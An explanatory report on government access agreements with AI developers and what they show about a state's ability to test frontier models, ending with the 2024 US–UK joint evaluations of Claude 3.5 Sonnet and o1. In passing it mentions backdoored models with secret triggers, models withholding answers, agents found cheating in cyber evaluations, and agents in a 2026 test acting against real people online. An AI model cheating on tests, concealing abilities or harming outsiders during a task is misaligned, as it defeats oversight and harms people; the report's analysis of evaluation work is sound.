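# Do model access agreements and joint evaluations show what a government can test?

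## What access agreements are and what a government needs in order to test

An access agreement is a document under which an AI developer lets a government body test its models. Most are memoranda of understanding, which set out what both sides intend but are not legally binding. Governments seek them because a few companies build the most advanced models, keep them on their own servers and do most of the safety testing themselves. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that nobody outside the companies could verify the results.

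The two best-known government testers are British and American, and both have changed their names. The British one grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers attributed the new name to a closer focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. NIST says it was re-established as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation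 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and NIST now writes "SI" for the commercial systems it used to call AI. Most of the centre's publications so far came out under the name CAISI.

Outsiders see only part of what these bodies do. They can count the agreements and read the reports the institutes choose to publish, including a few joint evaluations, in which two or more institutes test the same model and coordinate or publish together. By December 2025, UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models and had shared the results mainly within government and with the companies. It had announced in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it would keep its methods confidential, to prevent anyone from gaming the tests, and would publish only "a select portion" of the results.

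A member of parliament or an allied government wants to know whether the state would find out if a company finished a model next month that could walk an amateur through making a pathogen, and whether it would find out before the model was released to the public. People use published reports and the number of access agreements as proxies, mostly because little else is public.

### The parts of testing capacity

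Testing capacity is what a government can find out about a model through its own work, and it depends first on staff. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) recorded that its department, with roughly 1,500 civil servants, had only one researcher in frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) in June of that year. If the government had signed an access agreement that month, it would have had one specialist to use it. By mid-2026, UK AISI counted more than 100 technical staff. Keeping them is a separate problem. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that those below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 and that many gave up pay packages worth millions. An access agreement stays in force even if the people who could use it leave. Testing also requires expertise beyond machine learning, since somebody has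 to judge whether a model's advice on growing a bacterium would work.

Staff also need their own tests, including question sets with marking schemes, simulated networks to break into, and baselines that show how people or older models do on the same work. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes designing, reviewing and approving tests, and even drafting the report, before the institute receives a model, because the release date leaves no time to do so later. A government that ran only the developer's tests could check the developer's results, but it would miss anything those tests didn't cover. Only a state can write some of the tests that bear on national security, because they draw on very sensitive knowledge, and the UK government gave this as one reason for having an institute.

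Testing a closed model takes computing that somebody has to pay for, which is easy to overlook because the model runs on the developer's machines. An AI agent (a model that works through software tools over many steps) uses computing for as long as it keeps trying. If testers stop it while its success rate is still climbing, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. As AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out, a failure may then reflect the budget rather than the model. In cyber tests with the firm Irregular, UK AISI found that the average cost of one run ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. A reliable estimate of a model's ability requires many tasks, each run several times. Governments also need their own machines if they want to retrain a model or study its internals outside the developer's premises.

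A government also needs secure rooms and networks. A laboratory that tests models with their filters off needs isolation and live monitoring. UK AISI acknowledged this in its *Incident Report* after agents in a July 2026 test acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. The laboratory also has to satisfy developers that their unreleased products will not leak. UK AISI gives code names to each main company and each pre-deployment exercise, and limits access to named lists of staff. Tests that use state secrets also need classified facilities.

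A government also needs enough time to test. UK AISI sorts its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Work that adds manual probing takes one to two weeks. A full exercise with outside experts, which may include a trial of whether the model helps people do a task, can take several weeks. The upper tiers are the ones that support firm conclusions, and they are the first to be dropped when a developer allows little time for testing.

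Authority to act is on the list because a government without it can discover what a model does but cannot do much about it. Britain's institute has never been a regulator, and from the start the government left release decisions with the companies. Its testers report their findings to the developer and rely on it to respond. Authority also affects access, because a body that could compel a test would not have to accept whichever model version and dates the company preferred.

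Having more of one of these parts does not necessarily make up for lacking another. A government with 100 researchers and no special access learns about a closed model roughly what a skilled customer could learn, and one with complete access but no biologist learns very little about biological risk. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of access itself, which they divide into access to the model, information about it and time to work. They accept that more of one can somewhat reduce the need for another, since a tester who can read more of the model's numerical output needs fewer repeats, which saves days. But they doubt that one can replace another. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Testers who can only put questions to the model will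 struggle to find one even if they have the whole training dataset.

### The levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public API (application programming interface), through which a program sends inputs to a model on the developer's servers and reads its outputs. Testers at this level use the same product that everyone can buy, with its safeguards on and a cap on the number of requests. They can check whether the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but only after the release, when it is too late for the result to affect it.

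Early API access lets testers use the same channel before a model's release, which makes a pre-deployment evaluation possible. They can test whether the new model is better than its predecessor at breaking into a simulated network, and the developer still has a chance to strengthen its safeguards before release.

When a model refuses a request through either kind of API, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. They can find out with a reduced-safeguard model. The developer either supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switches off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Testers can then check whether the model could correct a failed step in a pathogen recipe if safeguards didn't block the answer. NIST (2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI such models. UK AISI also asks for the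 ordinary version, since testers need both to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Visible reasoning and logs let testers investigate why an agent succeeded or failed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer (their "chain of thought"), but developers often show customers only a summary of it or nothing. Logs record each command that an agent issued. Using both, testers can check whether an agent failed because the task was too hard or because it refused halfway through. They also need to check whether it succeeded by cheating, which a score alone would not reveal. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

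Fine-tuning is further training on data that the tester chooses. It is one method of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It can help test whether a determined group with a modest set of examples could train the model out of its refusals or restore a skill that the developer tried to suppress. Developers who allow fine-tuning may also share log-probabilities, the likelihoods that the model assigns to each possible next word. Testers can use these to estimate how often the model would give a rare and dangerous answer, without waiting for one to appear by chance.

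White-box access lets testers examine a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computations they produce. Testers can read the model's activations (the intermediate values between input and output), alter them and watch what changes. For example, they might check whether a model that gives a wrong answer about a toxin internally represents the right one, which would suggest that it is withholding it. Developers can provide this access without handing over the weights, either by having testers work on company premises or by giving them an interface that exposes the model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers.

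Training data and internal documents come last because they are information about the model, not a way of using it. With them, a government can learn things that testing the model would not reveal, such as whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data, or whether its unpublished tests contradict its public claims. It is hard for outsiders to establish what the British institute gets at this level. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. The institute's description of its work, from about the same time, mentions "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if the companies discuss their safeguards and evaluation methods freely but don't disclose how they train their models.

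The usual labels for access leave out much of this detail. Charnock and colleagues use "black-box" for querying a model and reading its outputs, "grey-box" for fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals, and "white-box" for full access to the internals. Black-box access can include helpful-only versions and raw reasoning, so two governments could both announce black-box access before release while one tests a filtered product and the other tests a model that never refuses and shows its reasoning. A higher level also does not always include everything in the lower ones. Publishing a model's weights gives testers the internals but no information about the training data.

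### From signature to use

Once an agreement is in place, the developer still has to grant access to a particular model, the government has to run a test, the test has to yield a valid finding, and somebody has to use that finding.

| Link | What it depends on | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed | Willingness on both sides | An announcement |
| Access granted | The developer's choice of model, version and dates | For some models, a line in a published report |
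| Test run | Staff, prepared tests, computing, secure facilities, time | Published evaluations, including joint ones |
| Valid finding | Good elicitation and honest scoring | The method, where a report gives enough detail |
| Finding used | Someone with the power and the will to act | Very little; now and then a developer describes a fix |

The three signs that people cite most often relate to different links in the chain. The number of agreements, such as those US AISI signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, relates to the first link, and depth of access relates to the second. A published joint evaluation is evidence for the third, because it shows that the institutes obtained a model, ran something and cleared a text for release. How much evidence it gives for the fourth depends on what the authors disclose. Staff numbers and funding are inputs and fall outside the chain.

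Testing can fail at any stage. A developer that has signed a memorandum may still provide access late, or only to a heavily filtered version of a model. A government may also lack the staff to use the access it is offered. In early 2024, UK AISI said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and chose among them by estimated risk, based partly on the amount of computing used to train them. A completed test can understate a model's abilities if elicitation is weak, or overstate them if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score. In *Early lessons*, the institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be measuring anything near the most a model can do.

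The last step, using the test results, takes more than authority. A score on a set of hacking puzzles has no obvious consequence until someone has worked out how those skills lead to harm (a risk model) and what level of skill should trigger a response (a capability threshold). UK AISI wrote that it could not turn evaluation results into assessments of risk without rigorous risk modelling. In 2024 it had only begun to set thresholds.

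### What makes an indicator valid

An indicator is something observable that stands in for something that is not. It is valid to the extent that it would look different if the hidden thing were different. In terms of probability, let C mean that a government could find a dangerous ability in a new model, and let E be the sign that outsiders observe. Then E counts in favour of C only as far as this ratio exceeds 1:

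P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

If developers sign a memorandum with any friendly government that asks, capable and incapable governments will hold agreements at about the same rate, so an agreement is almost no evidence of capacity. A detailed account of a difficult test, run on a reduced-safeguard model and checked against the logs, is stronger evidence, because a government without staff, tests and access would have trouble producing it. If an institute publishes only a selection of its work, it will often have no published report on a given danger, whether or not it could have found that danger, so a missing report is poor evidence of inability.

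Total years of staff experience is a reasonable measure of a government's capacity to test AI models, but it can mislead. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote in 2023 that his team had gathered more than 50 years of experience in 11 weeks, and that "if this is our metric for state capacity" it had risen tenfold. By February 2024 the total was over 165 years, across two dozen researchers. A team with no experience could hardly test at all. But the total rises by the same amount whether a recruit can build a biology test or duplicates what six colleagues already do, and it would have risen just as fast if no company had given the team access to a model.

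A false positive, in this setting, is an agreement without ability. Picture a government that has signed with five developers, employs three researchers, receives an ordinary API a few days before each release and runs public question sets that the developers have already run. It scores well on any count of agreements and would probably miss a danger that the developer had missed. A false negative is ability without an agreement: a defence laboratory, say, with its own weapons specialists and classified computers, which downloads open models, tests them thoroughly and never publishes a word. (Charnock and colleagues use "false negative" for something else, a test that overlooks a dangerous ability which the model has. A government can suffer from both kinds at once.)

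In the United States, counting the agreements signed by NIST's centre could give a false negative, because other parts of the government can also test models. NIST gives the centre the task of leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, whose specialists may join its tests. Some of the government's ability to test models therefore sits in bodies that sign no public agreements with developers. Capacity also varies by subject within a single institute. UK AISI began with the risks for which it had the skills in-house or could find a partner with them, so a strong published record on hacking is weak evidence of what the same government could discover in biology.

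## What the agreements promise, and what a count of them measures

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met representatives of nine AI companies to discuss testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair, records the outcome. Participants agreed that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in having outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". They would plan, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public testing capacity. They would also share results with other countries where a model was going to be deployed, if they could do so safely.

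The statement does not oblige any company to hand over a model. It contains no dates, no named models and no description of what access would consist of. It gives the main role in testing to host countries. Eight of the nine companies were American and the ninth, Mistral, was French, so most of the governments present agreed to give that role to another country. They did so with the reservation that countries where a model is deployed remain responsible for protecting their own citizens.

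### The American agreements

The first American agreements came ten months later, on 29 August 2024, when US AISI announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one sets a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from the company before and after their public release. The two sides would also do joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were much more specific than Bletchley. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that they also went further than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had given the Biden administration, because they let the government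 review models.

The memoranda are not legally binding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, contrasted them with a California AI safety bill that carried penalties for violations and was then awaiting the governor's signature. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the federal agreement, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level".

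NIST published only a summary of the memoranda, and no copy of the full text appears to be public. Outsiders therefore don't know what makes a model "major", how many days before release the institute gets it, whether the safeguards are off, or who decides what the institute may publish. A company could honour everything in the public description by handing over one model, with its safeguards on, the day before release. The real terms may be much better than that, but we can't learn them by counting the agreements.

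In May 2026, the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the agreements to officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and to a July 2025 pledge to vet models for national security risks. Under the public terms, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the developers. The agreements support testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies who join the tests give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

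Two of the terms are less binding than they appear. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which describes a common practice rather than a duty. NIST also says officials drafted the agreements with the flexibility to respond to advances in AI. Flexible wording lets CAISI ask for a new kind of test without amending the agreement, but it presumably also lets a developer decline.

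CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements too. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The 2024 announcement was about safety risks and how to reduce them, while the 2026 one is mainly about national security and includes understanding "the state of international AI competition" among its purposes. The content of the agreements had evidently changed, though it is impossible to know how much without the texts. A count would have missed the change because the same two agreements were in place before and after the renegotiation.

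NIST also reported "more than 40" completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It gave this total after describing tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so anywhere from a handful to nearly all of the evaluations could be pre-release tests. It is also unclear whether the total includes CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Axios mentions and which no memorandum covered. CAISI had already reached the total by the day it announced three of its five agreements.

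The two parties to an agreement can give different impressions of it. NIST's announcement put pre-deployment evaluation first. Microsoft's, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, referred to "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models" but mostly discussed method: shared datasets, reproducible workflows and better ways to probe a system for unexpected behaviour and misuse. It did not mention access before release. Someone classifying the agreement would record a research partnership if they relied on Microsoft's announcement, but a right to test if they relied on NIST's.

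### The British memoranda

Britain has published the full text of three memoranda with developers, and little of it concerns testing. The first, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025), is mostly about improving online public services, along with scientific research, supply chains and start-ups. Under one bullet point, Anthropic and UK AISI are to continue "their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks, but it sets no terms for access.

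The agreement with OpenAI followed in July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has sections on AI adoption in the public and private sectors, on infrastructure and on exchanging technical information. Under the last of these, the parties "may" expand an existing partnership between OpenAI and UK AISI to include a new information-sharing programme. The text does not cover testing models before release.

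Google DeepMind's commitment, from December 2025, is firmer. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the company to giving UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". This commitment doesn't specify a date or model version, or mention safeguards. The same document also offers "priority access" to British scientists who want to use the company's research tools, so the term doesn't seem to be specific to testing. The memorandum lasts 36 months and, like the other two, is voluntary and not legally binding.

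Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026, alongside its American one. The British agreement covers research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations.

British testing began before the published agreements, so their dates don't show when it started. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to US AISI, FedScoop reported. The published memorandum with Anthropic came eight months later. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023. The company's memorandum came two years after that work began. They present the memorandum as a step beyond testing, into joint research on monitoring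 models' reasoning and on AI's social, emotional and economic effects. The institute and these companies may well have had earlier arrangements that neither side published.

### Agreements in other countries

Japan's institute has signed two memoranda of cooperation and published a short summary of each, neither of which mentions access to a model. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes an agreement with Anthropic to exchange information and best practice on how companies can evaluate their models. The later agreement with OpenAI, summarised in Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), is even weaker, as the parties agree to "explore opportunities for cooperation" and to exchange views.

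South Korea signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026. Digital Today reported that the country's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI will share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks, and that they plan an assessment framework suited to the Korean language and society. The science ministry's memorandum with Anthropic comes closer to testing. Anthropic (2026) described it as including work with the institute on "evaluating model safety in the Korean language", and Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* adds red-team exercises, in which testers attack autonomous agents to find their weaknesses. Neither description includes access to models before their public release.

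Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, before the country's AI Safety Institute was fully set up. The memorandum (Australian Government, 2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the institute, and states that it is not intended to have legal effect. Eight weeks later, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) described the institute as "currently being established".

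Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, signed an agreement with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reports that they will jointly develop ways to test models, including across languages. According to TechNode Global, they will also write a white paper as part of exploring how governments could obtain access to frontier models for safety and security tests. In effect, Singapore has agreed to study how to get the access that people assume such agreements provide.

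| Parties and date | Public terms on testing | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 (since renegotiated) | Access to "major new models" before and after release | Summary |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Evaluation before and after release; classified settings | Summary |
| UK with Anthropic, 2025 | Continued research collaboration | Full text |
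| UK with OpenAI, 2025 | Possible expansion of an existing partnership | Full text |
| UK with Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | Full text |
| UK with Microsoft, 2026 | Joint testing and research on methods | Company announcement |
| Japan with Anthropic, 2025, and OpenAI, 2026 | Exchange of methods and views | Summaries |
| South Korea with OpenAI, 2026 | Exchange of methods and benchmarks | Press reports |
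| South Korea with Anthropic, 2026 | Korean-language evaluation; red-teaming of agents | Company announcement, press reports |
| Australia with Anthropic, 2026 | Technical exchanges | Full text |
| Singapore with Microsoft, 2026 | Joint work on test methods; study of how to structure access | Press reports |

The American agreements have the strongest stated terms, but their texts are not public, so readers cannot check those terms. The four agreements whose full texts are public contain only one promise of access in total.

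### Deals that are not about testing

Some other agreements between governments and AI companies are easy to mistake for testing agreements. Singapore's memorandum with OpenAI is an investment deal that covers an applied AI laboratory, training and wider public use of AI, with more than S$300 million from the company. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, announced it in *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. Much of the British memorandum with OpenAI is similar, but one section touches on the work of UK AISI, so the two parts need to be considered separately.

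Procurement agreements do not reliably show which developers let the government test their models. A few days before CAISI's announcement in May 2026, the Pentagon said that it had reached agreements with seven AI companies to run their products on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over limits on military use, Insurance Journal reported, but it had been one of the first two companies to let NIST's centre test their models.

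The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is probably the most likely to cause confusion, because it is about safety and prominent companies signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the commitments are voluntary and concern the companies' own controls, audits and board oversight. Counting the signatures as testing agreements would credit the government with access to the models of Nvidia, which is best known for making chips. Not all of CAISI's own agreements are with frontier developers. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computation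 between organisations.

A count of memoranda can also leave out other routes to access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under a June 2026 executive order, the US government asks participating developers to give it certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. A count of CAISI's agreements would not include this access.

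### South Korea, counted four ways

South Korea's agreement with OpenAI shows how much a count depends on what is counted. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that when the country's institute signed, the science ministry presented South Korea as the fourth country to form such a partnership, after the United States, Britain and Japan. That ranking counts an American agreement on access to major new models the same as a Japanese agreement to explore cooperation, which was then less than three weeks old.

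The table below compares South Korea with the two governments whose testers are best known. It covers agreements with frontier developers up to August 2026, but not investment or procurement deals.

| What is counted | United States | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers signed | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Developers whose public terms include testing of, or access to, their models | 5 | 2 | 1 |
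| Developers whose public terms include access before release | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Models covered | "Major new models" in the 2024 terms; otherwise unspecified | "Frontier models" of two developers | Unspecified |
| Evaluations completed | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | More than 30 models (December 2025) | 42 models (August 2026) |
| Any known tests before release | Yes | Yes | None |

The table counts developers signed, and South Korea comes last with two. A count of documents would give it three, because the ministry had already signed a broader cooperation memorandum with OpenAI in October 2025. Counting only agreements with a testing clause gives it one. That last count depends on judgement, since a strict reader might not accept Korean-language evaluation as testing for dangerous capabilities, and a generous one might add Britain's research collaboration with Anthropic to the British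 total.

The number of models these agreements cover is not publicly known, though it should be the most useful measure. Nobody has published a list of the models covered by any of them, and the agreements give no public definition of "major" or "frontier".

By evaluations completed, South Korea is level with the United States or ahead of it. Its figure of 42 comes from the science ministry, as reported in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The comparison is rough because the dates differ by up to eight months, evaluations vary widely in depth, and South Korea and Britain count models while the United States counts evaluations, of which one model can have several. The same article reports that the Korean institute has never evaluated a model before its release, and that the country has no legal or institutional channel for doing so. South Korea therefore falls from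 first place to last in the table's next row, which bears on whether a government would discover a danger in time to affect a release.

The ministry gave Money Today another measure, the publication of results on commercial models. It put South Korea ahead on this measure, crediting Britain with only two joint projects with the United States and several other countries with nothing. The definition must have been narrow, because the same article describes a published British report on an OpenAI model that UK AISI had tested before release. Within two months, the ministry had used two different counts, and both put South Korea near the front.

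The trend also depends on what is counted. The number of developers with an announced American testing agreement stayed at two from August 2024 until May 2026, when it rose to five in a day. The 40 or so evaluations took place while the number was still two. Britain had no published memoranda until February 2025 and had three by December of that year, but its testers were working on companies' models throughout the period when it had none. The row for access before release is more misleading, because it still shows Britain at zero although UK AISI has tested models from at least two companies before their release.

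### The case for counting, and how well it holds up

People have three reasons to count agreements. First, a government cannot test a closed model before its release unless the developer grants access, so access is necessary, though not sufficient. Second, an agreement burdens the developer. Its engineers have to prepare a model for outsiders in the busiest weeks before a launch, it takes some risk of a leak, and the testers may find something embarrassing. Companies that accept these burdens presumably take the testers seriously. Third, the count is public, so outsiders can verify it, which they can't do with a minister's assurance that officials have the matter in hand. Anyone can check, for example, whether Microsoft has announced an agreement with CAISI.

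Meta's case offers some evidence for the second argument. In June 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as the lone holdout among major American developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House had called on Meta to submit its models. In August, Meta was still missing from Money Today's list of companies in CAISI's programme. If signing committed a company to nothing, Meta would have had little reason to wait, and the administration little reason to press. Counting is most useful here if the report gives "five out of six large American developers" rather than just "five", because readers can then work out whose models the government may not see in advance.

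However, the episode also makes signed agreements weaker evidence of the government's capacity to test models. If companies sign under pressure from the White House, their signatures reflect that pressure at least as much as the skill of CAISI's testers.

The argument from necessity holds for access but not for memoranda. Britain got access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a published memorandum, a false negative, and Australia signed one before its institute was operating, a false positive. Cases of both kinds push the ratio from the previous section towards 1. Two cases can't show how close to 1 it is, but they suggest that a signed memorandum with no stated terms on access should change a reader's opinion of what a government can test very little.

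Most of the burden of an agreement comes from providing access, so a memorandum without access avoids most of that burden. Exchanging views on benchmarks with the Japanese institute takes some staff time and exposes no unreleased model. An agreement that includes pre-release testing with the safeguards off is a costly signal, and it may be the only kind here that is. A later section covers whether the developers then deliver.

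The count of agreements is public but not comparable, because it includes everything from a framework for testing unreleased models in classified facilities to a plan for a white paper. The usual remedy would be to weight each agreement by its terms, but the terms of all five American agreements are unpublished. Counts also tend only to rise. The memorandum with Google DeepMind will lapse after 36 months unless the parties renew it, but those with OpenAI and Anthropic have no end date, so a tally would still include them if the collaboration stopped.

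Comparisons between countries are also skewed because the developers are concentrated in the United States. All five companies with CAISI agreements are American or have an American parent. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum with the British government is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The American government can press these companies in ways that the Australian and South Korean governments cannot, and it is also a very large customer. Part of the difference between five agreements and one is therefore due to where the developers are based. An Australian institute would have a harder time getting an agreement than an American one, even if its biologists were much better.

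Counting agreements may also change what governments sign. A ministry that announces its country as the fourth in an alliance gets most of the political benefit on the day of the signing, whatever the document contains. Companies benefit too. Anthropic announced its Korean memorandum in the same post as its new Seoul office and a list of corporate customers. This doesn't show bad faith, and a young institute may need to exchange methods before it can make use of a model. But both sides have a reason to sign something, and neither has much reason to hold out for difficult terms if observers only count signatures. Between late October 2025 and mid-June 2026, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea signed six memoranda with developers that mention AI safety or testing. The public terms of all six lack any commitment to give the government a model before its release.

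## The joint US–UK evaluations of 2024

A joint evaluation takes far more work than a memorandum, so it should be better evidence of what a government can test. The American and British institutes published two in late 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and one on OpenAI's o1 (18 December). Newer models have since overtaken both. Epoch AI's *o1*, an entry in a database of AI models, ranks o1 first of 86 models at its release and 124th of 248 by mid-2026. The scores are out of date, but the reports are still useful evidence about the testers because they describe how the staff worked, what went wrong and which limits they worked under.

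### The agreement, and what "joint" meant

The exercises go back to a memorandum that the two governments signed on 1 April 2024. The US Department of Commerce names the signatories as Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore staff exchanges and carry out "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". They would also share information, subject to national laws and contracts.

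This was a modest plan, because anyone can test a publicly accessible model through the ordinary API. The two governments could have kept that promise without asking a developer for anything. They went further and tested two unreleased models, which required Anthropic and OpenAI to give both institutes access. US AISI had signed its memoranda with the companies at the end of August, less than eight weeks before Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October. The mention of contracts also matters, because a developer's terms with one institute could limit what that institute told the other.

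The institutes had already exchanged results after UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called Anthropic's decision to share that model rare and reported that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were understood to have given the British institute models by then. In the autumn, both institutes had access to the upgraded model and tested it.

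US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests, however. Their technical report on Sonnet said that each had run "independent tests" and that they had worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing "parallel", which seems fair. The institutes shared a basic agent design and some comparison models, and they published a single report. US AISI also adapted its cyber and machine-learning tests to run on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework. The only test material both institutes used was HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and they used it only on Sonnet.

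Splitting the work this way allows more to be tested in the time available, but it gives up one of the main benefits of having two testers. If two laboratories measure the same thing with the same test and get different answers, at least one of them has a problem to find. If they use different tests, a disagreement could come from the tests, the agents or chance, and it is hard to tell which.

### How the tests ran

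Both exercises took place during a limited period of access before release. Neither technical report gives the length of that period. Staff first ran early versions of their tests on a "development set" of separate practice tasks, so that tuning would not inflate the scores. They read the results by hand to find problems that were holding the model back, and changed the prompts or the software around the model to fix them. Then they ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote them up. Each developer received the initial findings before it released its model.

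Most of the cyber and software tests ran the model as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated virtual environment and included the output in the next message. In US AISI's cyber tests, this continued until the model found the answer or had produced 100 messages. Each model had ten attempts at each task.

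The main cyber score is Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. It suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. A task solved once in ten attempts counts as much as one solved every time.

Problems arose in the testing of both models. After its full run on Sonnet, UK AISI found that its Python tool was timing out and that the agent was not getting the name of the machine it was supposed to attack. Staff corrected both errors. They also checked the answers by hand and gave credit where the agent had found the solution but submitted it in the wrong format.

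The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested had worse faults, making mistakes when it called tools and formatted its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but some faults remained after the first full run. Staff went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and repeated the full run.

These repairs are good evidence of skill. A team that could only run a benchmark and record the score would have mistaken the software faults for limits of the model. However, corrections made after a full run weaken the separation between practice tasks and scored ones, although fixing a missing hostname is unlikely to inflate a model's score much.

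### The results on Sonnet and o1

The table shows the main scores outside biology and safeguards. Each cell gives the score of the model under test, then the best score among the older models that the institute ran for comparison, which the reports call reference models.

| Test | Sonnet / best reference | o1 / best reference |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber tasks | 32.5% / 35% | 45% / 35% |
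| UK: cyber tasks, technical non-expert level | 90% / 82% | 79% / 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% / 29% | 36% / 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% / 46% | 48% / 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% / 64% | 50% / 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% / 35% | 57% / 58% |

US AISI's cyber tasks came from Cybench, a Stanford benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional hacking competitions. UK AISI used 47 tasks, of which 15 came from a public competition and 32 were written privately by its own staff and outside experts. Reviewers graded each task by the skill level it required, such as "technical non-expert" (for example, a software engineer who knows little about security) or "apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience).

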